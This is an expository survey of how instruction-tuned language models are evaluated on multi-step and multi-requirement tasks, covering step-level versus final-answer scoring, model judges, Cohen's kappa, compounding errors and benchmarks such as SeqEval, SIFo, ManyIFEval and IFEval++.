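# Evaluating instruction-tuned models on multi-step tasks: paraphrase, intermediate steps and final answers

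## What is scored when a model follows several instructions in order

Instruction-following evaluation measures how well a language model carries out a request written in ordinary language. If the request contains one task, a grader decides whether the output fulfills it. If it contains several, the grader can check whether the final answer is right, whether each intermediate step is sound, and whether the model still succeeds when the request is reworded. Researchers score each of these separately, and the scores often differ.

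A language model is first trained to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions. The models evaluated here have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains them to answer by using examples that pair an instruction with a response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to projects such as FLAN and T0 and describes it as standard practice today. Instruction tuning seems to change a model's style more than its knowledge. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites work in which most of the changes in a tuned model's word choices involved stylistic words such as transitions, while the factual content came from the untuned model.

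A sequential instruction is a single request that contains several tasks to do in order, where later tasks may use the results of earlier ones. How well a model follows such instructions depends a lot on what its tuning examples contain. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, pointed out that popular tuning collections hold mostly one-task instructions. They then asked models to repeat a question and answer it. Meta's open model Llama 3 8B did both in 27% of 100 cases after tuning on Alpaca, a public collection. The version that Meta had tuned on unpublished data did both in 97%.

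### Parallel and dependent instructions

"Write about a school day in under 200 words, and avoid the word 'today'" contains two parallel instructions, because a writer can follow them in either order and succeed at one without the other. Instructions are dependent when each step works on the result of the last. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that only looks dependent, which is translating a passage and then answering a question about it. A model can answer from the original passage even if its translation is bad.

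The order of instructions can affect how well a model follows them, even when it makes no difference to the task. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues gave three small models 20 requests, each with six parallel requirements arranged in all 720 possible orders. How often a model met a requirement varied with the requirement's position, and the favourable positions differed between models.

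A benchmark also needs a rule for how one failure affects the rest of the score. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "And" requests, whose requirements hold all at once, from "Chain" requests, whose tasks come one after another. Each requirement is scored with yes-or-no questions, and in a Chain, a "no" on one task turns every later answer into a "no". GPT-4 scored 0.881 on And requests and 0.766 on Chain requests, but some of that drop may come from the rule. One Chain example asks for the year of the Mona Lisa, then its background, then its impact. A model that gets the year wrong receives no credit for describing the impact, even if it does so well. However, the rule brought the automatic scores closer to human preferences between pairs of responses, raising agreement from 0.574 to 0.614.

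### One small request, several scores

For example, a model might be asked to replace "Paris" with "Warsaw" in the text "Marie Curie worked in Paris", insert "often" before "worked", and then count the words. A correct trace (the written steps that lead to the answer) gives "Marie Curie worked in Warsaw", then "Marie Curie often worked in Warsaw", and then the answer, 6.

Suppose a model forgets the replacement, writes "Marie Curie often worked in Paris" and answers 6. It still gets a perfect final-answer score, because that score compares only the last output with the reference, and replacing one word with another doesn't change the word count. A correct final answer shows that the earlier steps were correct only when every possible mistake in them would change the answer.

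Looking at the steps catches the omission, though how much it costs depends on the rule.

| Scoring rule | Replace | Insert | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer only | ignored | ignored | right | 1 of 1 |
| Each step judged from the text it started with | wrong | right | right | 2 of 3 |
| Each step's output compared with the reference output | wrong | wrong | right | 1 of 3 |
| A failed step fails every later step | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 3 |

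The score of 2 out of 3 uses the definition of step accuracy from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which counts an update as correct if it is the right change to the current state, whether or not that state was right. This score is more useful to someone who wants to know which operation the model is bad at, while someone who needs the edited sentence will care more that the whole job failed. In first-error location, the task of naming the earliest wrong step, the answer is the replacement step under all three step-based rules.

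*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, takes a middle course. A later step that only restates an earlier mistake can still count as correct, but a step that uses the mistake as a premise counts as wrong. If a model reports a dog bark that is not on the recording and then picks an answer because of the bark, both steps count as wrong. Graders could reasonably differ on how this rule applies to the Marie Curie example, since the count is made on the wrong sentence but doesn't depend on the city's name.

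Paraphrase sensitivity is how much a model's results change when a request is reworded, for example as "Swap the city for Warsaw, put 'often' in front of the verb, and say how many words there are now." The model might complete all three steps with this wording. Its step score would then rise from 2 to 3 out of 3, but its final answer would still be 6, so comparing only final answers would show no sensitivity.

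A paraphrased instruction has to ask for the same thing as the original. "Swap the city for the Polish capital" adds a geography question, and failing that question would not show that a model has trouble with phrasing. The choice of wordings can also bias the result. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) used ten equivalent instructions for judging whether a passage answers a query, and fixed the set before evaluating any model. An evaluator can average scores over the wordings or, more strictly, give credit only when the model succeeds on all of them.

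### Valid steps, and steps that the answer depends on

A trace can fail on step validity, which is whether a step follows from the task, the supplied material and the earlier steps, or on step dependence, which is whether the model's answer relies on that step. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish these as validity and faithfulness. They propose testing dependence by changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

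In the Marie Curie task, a model could write the correct edited sentence but get its answer of 6 by adding one to the length of the original. The step would be valid, but the answer would not depend on it. An experimenter could test for this dependence by changing the written sentence to "Marie Curie very often worked in Warsaw" and letting the model continue. An answer of 7 would indicate dependence. Changing the city would not test this, because the count should stay the same. Conversely, if a model fails to insert "often", counts the words in its own faulty sentence and answers 5, its answer depends on an invalid step.

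How often a model's answer depends on its written steps varies a great deal with the task. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of two to six lookups among invented words, where each lookup needs the result of the one before. When they edited a step in the text written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer switched to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases. In a stricter test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the step with those from a run where the step had a different value. This switched the answer in 76.9% of cases. Replacing the underlying fact in the prompt switched it in only 83%, so most of the effect that the method could detect came through the steps. The experiment covers two small models from one family, on a task that offers few ways to reach the answer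 without the written steps.

A model's answer can depend much less on its intermediate steps when it has another way to reach that answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on tasks where an intermediate result fully determines the answer, as a sentence determines its word count. Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode was switched off. In one task, the model traces the variables of a short program and then states the program's output. The largest Qwen 3 model gave an output consistent with its own trace in 74% of cases, but stayed consistent both before and after the trace was edited in only 16%. It could presumably recompute the output from the program, which was still in its context. On a grading task, where the mark is the sum of checklist scores, the corresponding figures for the same model were much closer, at 83% and 70%. Some of these failures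 are probably miscalculations, because the problem largely disappeared when an external tool derived the answer from the edited steps.

Ordinary mathematics falls somewhere between these cases. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in single steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. For over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on a set of competition problems, the average change was half a percentage point or less. The researchers call these steps decorative, and some were correct self-checks. A step could also score this low if the model silently corrected the altered number. But deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly intact in another large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, which suggests that many of them were unnecessary.

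Models can correct an error in their reasoning without stating the correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports right final answers after corrupted reasoning, even when the experimenters removed the question and left the model only the corrupted reasoning. Since a right answer can follow a faulty step, it is weak evidence that the steps were sound.

### Three kinds of grader

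A rule-based check is a program that decides whether an output meets a requirement by matching, counting or recomputing. For the word count, it looks for a 6. The outputs it accepts are nearly always right. On questions that a rule can settle, Wen and colleagues got 95.36% agreement with human graders by using rules, against 82.02% for GPT-4 judging alone. But a program that expects "6" may reject "six", and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such rejections of correct answers are frequent in mathematics.

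A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output or steps, can handle unexpected phrasing and requirements that no program can check, such as a friendly tone. It is also cheaper and faster than a person, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes. Its main weakness is a tendency to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, cites a judge with 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) on a set of mathematics problems. Some judges accept even a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase, which raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. One specialised grader in the same synthesis had the opposite tendency, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

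Human raters can judge whether an output serves the person who asked for it, so researchers test automatic graders against them. But human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The judge's measured accuracy therefore depends on whether it has to match one expert or the majority.

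Many benchmarks use more than one kind of grader. *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads its instructions over several turns of a conversation, uses programs to check format requirements and a model judge to grade open-ended ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can flatter a grader. If 95% of answers are right and a judge approves everything it sees, it agrees with a perfect rater 95% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Reliability without Validity* (2026) sets it out, kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance:

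κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge that approves everything gets 0.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, had a model judge and human raters mark the same answers right or wrong. They agreed that 61.2% were right and 27.1% were wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.883. The judge alone approved another 0.9%, and the humans alone another 10.8%, which brings the totals to 62.1% for the judge and 72.0% for the humans. If both had marked answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on (0.621 × 0.720) + (0.379 × 0.280) = 0.553 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. Two of the benchmark's authors, rating independently, reached 0.88 with each other.

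Kappa doesn't show which grader is right when graders disagree. A judge's consistency with itself doesn't show that its verdicts are right either. *Reliability without Validity* found judges that were almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next but still strongly favoured answers because of their position in the prompt.

### How errors add up over steps

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its chance of getting ten steps right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of success over N steps as (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the error rate per step, provided that the errors are independent and that the final answer is right exactly when every step is right. The Marie Curie task does not meet the second condition.

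Sinha and colleagues use the formula in reverse to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success drops below one half. With 95% accuracy per step, that happens at step 14, and with 99%, at step 69. A gain of four percentage points, which would look minor on a test of single steps, lets a model handle tasks about five times as long.

Success rates on parallel requirements multiply in much the same way. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve requirements at a time and checked every requirement by program. With eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so the joint success rate is roughly the product of the separate rates. The pooled figures do not fit this pattern,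 since 0.41 to the eighth power is under 0.1%. Averaging over strong and weak models probably explains much of the difference, because a few strong models can supply most of the joint successes. The calculation should therefore use a single model's rates on the specific requirements being tested.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend over a sequence. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a language model's errors are not independent because the model refers back to its own output as it writes. This dependence can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, gave them all the numbers and the plan, and inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

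A long run of correct steps is still possible. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a fixed recipe that turns a text into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each needed exact numbers from earlier ones. At 95% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success about 4 times in 100,000. On one hosting service, the model produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that finished, which is consistent with the formula if accuracy is about 99.8% per call. Another 71 runs on that service never produced a code, including some development runs that the researchers had aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy to about 99.2%. The failures also clustered more than independent errors would. Seven of the long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure, and all seven failed.

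## SeqEval and SIFo: scoring a sequence by its parts and by its last answer

An evaluator can test whether a model follows sequential instructions by looking for a response to every task in the request, or by checking the last answer and inferring that the earlier steps went well. In 2024, Hu and colleagues built the benchmark SeqEval to look for every response, while Chen and colleagues designed SIFo so that checking the last answer would be enough. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but they still show what each measure detects and what it misses.

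### How SeqEval turns one task into several

Hu and colleagues started from AlpacaEval, an existing collection of open-ended requests, and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite them with three kinds of edit. "Decompose" splits a task in two, "prefix" adds a task before the existing ones, and "suffix" adds one after them. For instance, "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" could become:

- "Outline a story about a lighthouse keeper, then write it" (decompose)
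- "List five facts about lighthouses, then write a story about a lighthouse keeper" (prefix)
- "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper, then suggest a title" (suffix)

In the first of four rounds, the researchers picked among the three edits at random. In the later rounds, they allowed only prefixes and suffixes. 10% of the benchmark's requests come from the first round, 20% from the second, 30% from the third and 40% from the fourth, so most have gone through three or four edits.

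This procedure doesn't require a later task to depend on an earlier one. For example, a model can write the story without the list of facts, though the title depends on the story. A model can therefore skip a task and do well on the rest, so Hu and colleagues measure attempts separately from quality. Their following rate is the share of requests for which a model produces an answer to every task, right or wrong. People or GPT-4-Turbo usually decide this by reading the response. Where a reference exists for the intermediate text, as it does for a translation, the researchers use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

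GPT-4-Turbo also rates the quality of each response from 1 to 5. One rating covers the whole response, so a 3 could mean two mediocre answers or a good answer and a missing one.

### Attempting both parts of a request

The repeat-then-answer test took its questions from the common-sense quiz CommonsenseQA. Hu and colleagues reviewed the responses by hand and recorded the repetition and the answer separately. The full results show how unevenly models can treat two parts of a request.

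| Model | Repeated (%) | Answered (%) | Did both (%) | ROUGE-L for the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before instruction tuning | 94 | 11 | 6 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, before instruction tuning | 41 | 20 | 7 | 63 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned on Alpaca | 33 | 69 | 27 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned on a sequential Alpaca | 96 | 95 | 95 | 53 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30 | 81 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 89 | 97 | 89 | 39 |

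Llama-2-70B-Chat both repeated the question and answered it in 89 cases, and it never repeated a question without answering it. The Alpaca model answered without repeating the question in 42 cases, repeated it without answering in 6, and did neither in 25. Checking only for an answer at the end would give it a score of 69%. Before instruction tuning, Mistral-7B nearly always repeated the question but rarely answered it.

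ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether a model repeated the question. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3-8B scored 63 but repeated the question in only 41 cases. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 39, although it repeated the question in 89 cases. One possible reason is that extra text, such as a long explanation, lowers the score even when the model repeats the whole question.

This matters because the researchers also used ROUGE-L to decide whether models attempted a translation. On XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, they told models to translate the input into English and then answer, in ten languages. Llama-3-8B with ordinary tuning did both parts in 5.4% of cases but answered 38.5% of the questions correctly. After sequential tuning, it did both parts in 75.7% of cases and answered 44.7% correctly. ROUGE-L may be wrong about many individual responses, but such errors are unlikely to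 account for a difference of 70 points. Scoring only the final answer would show the six-point gain in accuracy but not the much larger gain in following the instructions.

### What sequential tuning changes

Sequential instruction tuning trains a model on sequential instructions. Hu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrite existing tuning examples with the same three edits, or leave an example alone if it needed no change. They kept the number of examples constant. In concurrent work on what they call chain-of-instructions tuning, Hayati and colleagues instead trained on combinations of existing tasks.

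Tuning on sequential examples improved SeqEval results modestly. According to a model judge, Llama-3-8B tuned on Alpaca beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 46.3% of comparisons, and the version tuned on sequential examples beat it in 50.3%. The version tuned with WizardLM, a method that makes instructions harder or more varied but not sequential, won only 37.1%. The advantage of sequential tuning in both quality rating and following rate grew as the requests went through more rounds of edits.

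The sequential examples were also longer, with responses averaging 426 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 296 in the original Alpaca. To test whether length explained the gain, the researchers matched the examples one by one for length. The sequentially tuned model still scored higher on SeqEval, with 45.7% against 40.9%, but the model with ordinary tuning now did better on general tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for example, it scored 31.4% against 28.1%. Some of the general improvement from sequential tuning therefore probably came from longer training examples.

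In another comparison, Hu and colleagues split the sequences into 98,000 single-task training examples, and the SeqEval win rate fell to 11.9%. Training on the same tasks as a conversation, with one task per turn, gave 30.5%. Models seem to learn to complete several tasks in one response mainly by seeing such responses in training. The 11.9% may exaggerate this effect, because a model trained on single tasks probably writes shorter answers, which would put it at a disadvantage even on the tasks it attempts.

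### Order effects and the design of SIFo

Chen and colleagues wanted a benchmark in which skipping a step would spoil the result. They also wanted to avoid the order effects they had found in their pilot experiment on parallel requirements.

The pilot also compared requirements that applied to the whole response (such as writing in lower case), to a few sentences (such as including three bullet points), or to a few words (such as using a keyword). The best position differed between these kinds even within one model, so no single order is fair to every requirement. Each model answered 14,400 prompts, which is enough to detect an effect of order, but the 20 underlying requests are too few to estimate its general size.

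SIFo has only one sensible order for each request, because its steps build on each other. It contains 800 samples, 200 for each of four tasks:

- **Text modification.** The model inserts, replaces or deletes words in a Wikipedia passage of 25 to 45 words, over three to five steps. A program picks the operations at random.
- **Question answering.** The model answers a question about a passage, then rewrites the passage as if the answer were different, and does this two or three times.
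- **Mathematics.** The model solves a GSM8K problem that GPT-4 has split into two to six steps.
- **Security rules.** The model processes three to five commands, some of which come from users without permission or with the wrong password, and reports the current state after each one.

In one security example, a list of mountain tours contains the Himalayas and the password is "summit2024". The first command gives this password and changes it to "peakview". The second uses "peakview" to add the Alps, and the third tries to add the Rockies with the old password. The correct last answer is "Himalayas, Alps". A model that missed the password change would reject the Alps and accept the Rockies, so its last answer would show the mistake.

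The model receives all the steps in one prompt and must answer each in order, without explanations. A program then checks whether the words of the reference answer appear in the model's answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

Chen and colleagues report four metrics:

- **Sample-level accuracy** is the share of samples in which the model follows every instruction, which they determine from the last answer alone.
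- **Instruction-level accuracy** is the share of instructions that the model follows.
- **Instruction-following depth** is the number of steps that the model gets right before its first error.
- **Step-level accuracy** is the share of right answers at each position, such as all second steps.

If a model gets only the first and last of four steps right, its instruction-level accuracy is 50% and its depth is 1, but sample-level accuracy counts the whole sample as a success. The designers assume that this pattern does not occur.

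### SIFo's scores and the decline over steps

The table gives sample-level accuracy, in percent, for five of the eleven models that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Model | Text modification | Question answering | Mathematics | Security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0 | 43.5 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 18.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 39.0 |
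| Llama3-8B | 6.5 | 8.0 | 61.0 | 34.5 |

Models did worse at editing a short passage than at mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers of open models concentrate on the tasks in common benchmarks, which would favour mathematics. The scoring probably contributes too, because a mathematics answer is a single number, while a text-modification answer is a whole passage in which one stray word can count as a failure. For example, the researchers list an error in which Llama3-70B wrote "Marshall Walt Reading" where the reference had "Marshall Reading Walt". The scores therefore don't rank the tasks by how hard it is to follow a sequence.

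Accuracy fell with each step for all models, and the drop was already significant at the second step. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus generally declined less than the open models, except on text modification. On question answering, Claude 3 Opus followed 70.3% of instructions but got the last one right in 43.5% of samples. On average, it completed 2.65 of 4.6 steps before its first error.

The scoring itself produces much of this decline, because comparing each step with the reference output can turn one early mistake into several, as in the Marie Curie example. Position may also matter. Since the order is fixed, the fifth step always comes late in the prompt and always depends on four earlier steps that could be wrong, so SIFo can't separate the effect of position from the effect of earlier errors.

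Newer scores are scarce. LLM Stats' *SIFO* page lists 0.773 for Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking, but it spells out the name as "Simple Instruction Following", so this may be a different test. Even if it is the same test, the single figure doesn't show how the model did on each task. In Pai and Xian's experiment, gpt-oss-120b completed a 196-call MD5 computation, which suggests that a strong model could now easily make a few edits to a short passage.

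### Whether the last answer is enough

Chen and colleagues write that a model can give the right last answer only by following every earlier instruction. For mathematics and security rules, they asked GPT-4 to write samples that meet this condition, and people then reviewed them. Their own scores can be used to test the assumption.

Llama3-70B gave the right last answer in 36 of the 200 text-modification samples (18%). Its reported average depth is 0.40. Allowing for rounding, that is at most 81 steps over all 200 samples. Each sample has at least three steps, so 81 steps are enough for at most 27 complete successes. At least 9 of the 36 right last answers must therefore follow a step that the program scored as wrong. The same calculation for Qwen2-72B gives at least 4 out of 12.

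A misprint could also explain the mismatch, since at least one depth in the same table can't be right. Qwen2-7B has a depth of 0.28 on text modification but an instruction-level accuracy of 3.71%. With at most five steps per sample, that accuracy allows an average of no more than 0.19 correct steps per sample, including any after the first error. Swapping its depth with the 0.10 reported for DeepSeek-67B, one row above, would make both figures plausible.

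But a second metric supports the same conclusion for Llama3-70B. Its instruction-level accuracy on text modification is 16.63%, lower than its sample-level accuracy of 18%. The researchers must have computed instruction-level accuracy by averaging the share of right steps in each sample, because GPT-4's score is 51.02%, and 51.02% of the task's 800 steps isn't a whole number. With that method, if 18% of samples had every step right, instruction-level accuracy would be at least 18%. Llama3-70B on text modification is the only one of 44 combinations of model and task where instruction-level accuracy is lower than sample-level accuracy. The other 43 don't confirm that samples counted as correct have every step right, because partial successes in other samples can hide a few exceptions.

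If the figures are right, one of several possible explanations is that later edits can erase earlier ones. In one published sample, the third step inserts "Axis" before "iTunes" and the fourth deletes "Axis". A model that ignores the insertion still ends with the right passage. The program can easily produce such pairs because it picks operations at random.

A model can also carry out an edit too early. In the same sample, the first step was to delete "media", and Qwen2-72B deleted a "the" as well, which was the job of the second step. Its first passage was wrong, but deleting the remaining "the" would have put it right again. (In this case its later answers were wrong too.)

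Alternatively, the model may have done the work without getting credit for it. It might leave out an intermediate passage or format it in a way the program can't read. A small deviation can also cause a mismatch at one step and then disappear when a later step changes that part of the text.

An erased or premature edit is a real mistake that doesn't show in the last answer, whereas a missing passage or a failed match would mean that the step scores are too low. The published scores aren't enough to tell which of these explanations applies, but someone with the model's outputs could find out by reading the relevant samples.

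Scoring a sequence by its last answer is safer for some tasks than for others. In the security rules task, the list accumulates, so a wrongly accepted command usually remains visible at the end, but a wrong report along the way may not. For example, Llama3-70B answered "cosmos" when it was supposed to change a planetarium's password to "cosmos2024" and name the current shows. A model could make that mistake and still list the right shows at the end. In the question answering task, the last passage must include all the revisions but need not include the model's answers to the questions. Chen and colleagues describe this task as partially sequential.

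An earlier experiment found a much larger gap between last and intermediate steps. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers Naturally Understand Sequential Instructions?*, trained the language model T5 on SCONE, a dataset of multi-step instructions with three sub-tasks. When they supplied reference answers only for the last step, the model could do well on that step but extremely badly on the intermediate ones, depending on the sub-task. Spreading the same number of reference answers evenly over the steps greatly improved the intermediate results but lowered the final ones. A training method that used no intermediate answers helped on one sub-task and hurt on another. Because T5 was trained specifically for this task, the result doesn't show how often an instruction-tuned model behaves this way.

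### Multiplying the parts

When requirements are parallel, an evaluator can score each one separately and also measure how often a model meets all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks for this. ManyIFEval combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten requirements, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. StyleMBPP combines 500 programming problems with one to six style rules. The tasks stay the same as the number of requirements grows, and programs check every requirement.

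Their main metric, prompt-level accuracy, is the share of responses that meet all the requirements. For m prompts with n requirements each, it is

prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if response i meets requirement j and 0 if it does not. A single 0 makes the product for that response 0. Instruction-level accuracy is the plain average of all the sᵢⱼ.

With ten requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85% of the time and all ten 21% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would meet all ten 0.85^10, or about 20%, of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, met each requirement 98% of the time and all ten 78% of the time, compared with the 82% expected if its failures were independent. Both results fit Vasileva's finding that failures on different requirements are nearly independent.

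An average can still mislead if one requirement is much harder than the rest. With six style rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each rule 80% of the time on average, which would suggest that it followed all six 0.80^6, or 26%, of the time, but it did so only 1% of the time. The main cause was a limit of 79 characters per line, which the model followed in 97% of cases when it was the only rule and in 2% when there were five others.

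Harada and colleagues therefore multiplied the separate success rates of the requirements instead of raising an average to a power. Their predictions for six style rules were off by 31 percentage points on average when they measured each rule's success rate on its own, but by only 1 point when they measured the rates with all six rules present. The independence assumption held up well, but a requirement could become much harder to meet alongside others.

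The models' code passed its functional tests about as often with six style rules as with one, but the share of responses that followed all the rules fell sharply.

The product formula does not work for SIFo's instruction-level accuracy. GPT-4 got 51.0% of text-modification steps right. If those successes were independent, it would get every step right in about 8% of samples, given the mix of lengths, but it got the last answer right in 42.5%. Some of those samples may contain earlier errors, but the gap is still large. Successes cluster in the same samples because an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong too. To use the formula on dependent steps, an evaluator needs each step's success rate among samples where all earlier steps were right.

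Harada and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about instruction-following rates that depend on a model judge. With five requirements, 57.4% of responses met all of them by their programs' count, but 81.5% did according to GPT-4o as judge. With ten requirements, the rates were 21.3% and 65.7%. Many of these requirements involve counting letters or words, which is harder for a judge than noticing a missing translation, so SeqEval's rates are probably less inflated. But the judge's leniency grew with the number of requirements, and most SeqEval requests have several added tasks.

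More recent work combines parallel requirements with dependent steps. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions whose requirements the model has to work out. One such instruction might be "Use as many bullet points as the last digit of the year the Berlin Wall fell." The model has to recall 1989, take the 9 and write nine bullet points. A program can count the bullet points, but the count doesn't show how the model arrived at nine.

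On their test set, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 59.3% on CSR, presumably the share of requirements met, and 21.4% on ISR, presumably the share of instructions with every requirement met. The much smaller Qwen3-14B scored nearly the same, at 58.1% and 21.7%. Training on worked reasoning for such instructions, followed by reinforcement learning, raised Qwen3-32B from 59.1% to 80.8% on CSR and from 21.4% to 57.6% on ISR. The training and test instructions came from the same generator, which probably accounts for part of that gain. On the benchmark by Wen and colleagues that contains Chain and And requests, the same training raised the score only from 82.0% to 85.2%.

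## IFEval++ and Humanity's First Exam: requiring success on every variant of a task

Harada and colleagues gave a response credit only if it met every requirement in the request. Two newer benchmarks similarly require success on every version of a request. IFEval++ (2025) has ten versions of each request, and Humanity's First Exam (2026) has four versions of each task, with six runs on each version.

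Even the best models score much lower when they must succeed on every variant of a task than they do on a single try. This is partly because small error rates add up over ten or sixteen tries, just as they do over steps, and partly because some variants are harder than the original. The headline figures therefore overstate the effect of rewording alone.

### IFEval and its checking programs

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed IFEval, described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, to avoid relying on people or model judges to grade responses. Each of its 541 prompts sets a task, such as writing a blog post, and adds one or more requirements that a short program can check. The 25 types of requirement include using a minimum number of words, avoiding commas, writing entirely in capital letters and responding in JSON. Under the strict score, a model succeeds on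 a prompt only if its response meets every requirement.

If a response has to end with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting symbols break the match and the response fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, for which the program checks the response and seven altered copies of it. The copies leave out bold and italic symbols, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these, and the response passes if any of the eight versions does. The loose check can wrongly accept a response over its word limit, because deleting a line may bring it under. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one.

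Neither score covers the task itself. A blog post of the right length passes even if it is off topic.

Zhou and colleagues saw that a model might handle one phrasing of a requirement but not others. They had a language model reword every prompt, then checked and edited the rewordings by hand. This varied the phrasing across the benchmark, but each prompt still had only one wording, so the scores couldn't show whether a model would have succeeded with another.

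Newer models have little room to improve on IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured a strict score of 95.9% for GPT-5. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict IFEval scores next to scores on IFBench, a harder test with 58 types of requirement.

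### Three ways to vary a request

Dong and colleagues first tested the effect of changing only a number in the prompt. They turned 48 IFEval prompts about response length into templates and filled in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, each with "at least", "at most" and "around". That gave 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was very sensitive to the number, especially with "around". Even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, although any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. This is probably because any change to the prompt leads the model to write a different text, whose length may fall on the other side of the limit.

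IFEval++ adds nine new versions of each of the 541 prompts, three made by each of three methods. An original prompt might, for example, ask for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

- A rewording might ask for "a blog-style article" on strategies for better sleep, still with at least 400 words.
- A version with an extra requirement keeps the original text and adds a formatting rule, such as blank lines between paragraphs. The program ignores this rule when it scores the response.
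- A changed version might ask for around 450 words instead. If a requirement has no number or word to change, as with JSON, the task changes and the requirement stays.

A language model wrote the new versions from detailed instructions. When rewording, it had to keep every number, link and formatting rule, add nothing, and leave unchanged any sentence that the response must repeat word for word. It also had to write in English even if the original prompt was in another language, so rewording a non-English prompt changes its language too.

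Only the reworded versions test paraphrase sensitivity. The instructions for changed versions asked for tasks or requirements that were typically more challenging than the original ones, so a model may fail a changed version simply because it is harder. Adding a requirement also makes a task harder, because the model has to plan for it.

The score for one request with k versions is

reliable@k = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

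where sⱼ is 1 if the response to version j passes the strict check and 0 if it does not. The benchmark score is the average over all 541 requests. With k = 1, only the original prompt counts, so reliable@1 is the ordinary IFEval score. The test gets stricter as k grows, and it can also separate models better. When Dong and colleagues used rewordings alone, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well at small k, but GPT-4.1-mini was ahead at larger k.

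### Checking the new versions

If even one of the ten versions is impossible, no model can get credit for the request. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check every new version. It received the new prompt, the settings of the scoring program (such as "at least" and 400) and the program's code. It was to accept a version only if three conditions held:

- The prompt states every requirement that the program checks.
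- A response in the requested format can pass.
- Nothing else in the prompt contradicts the requirements.

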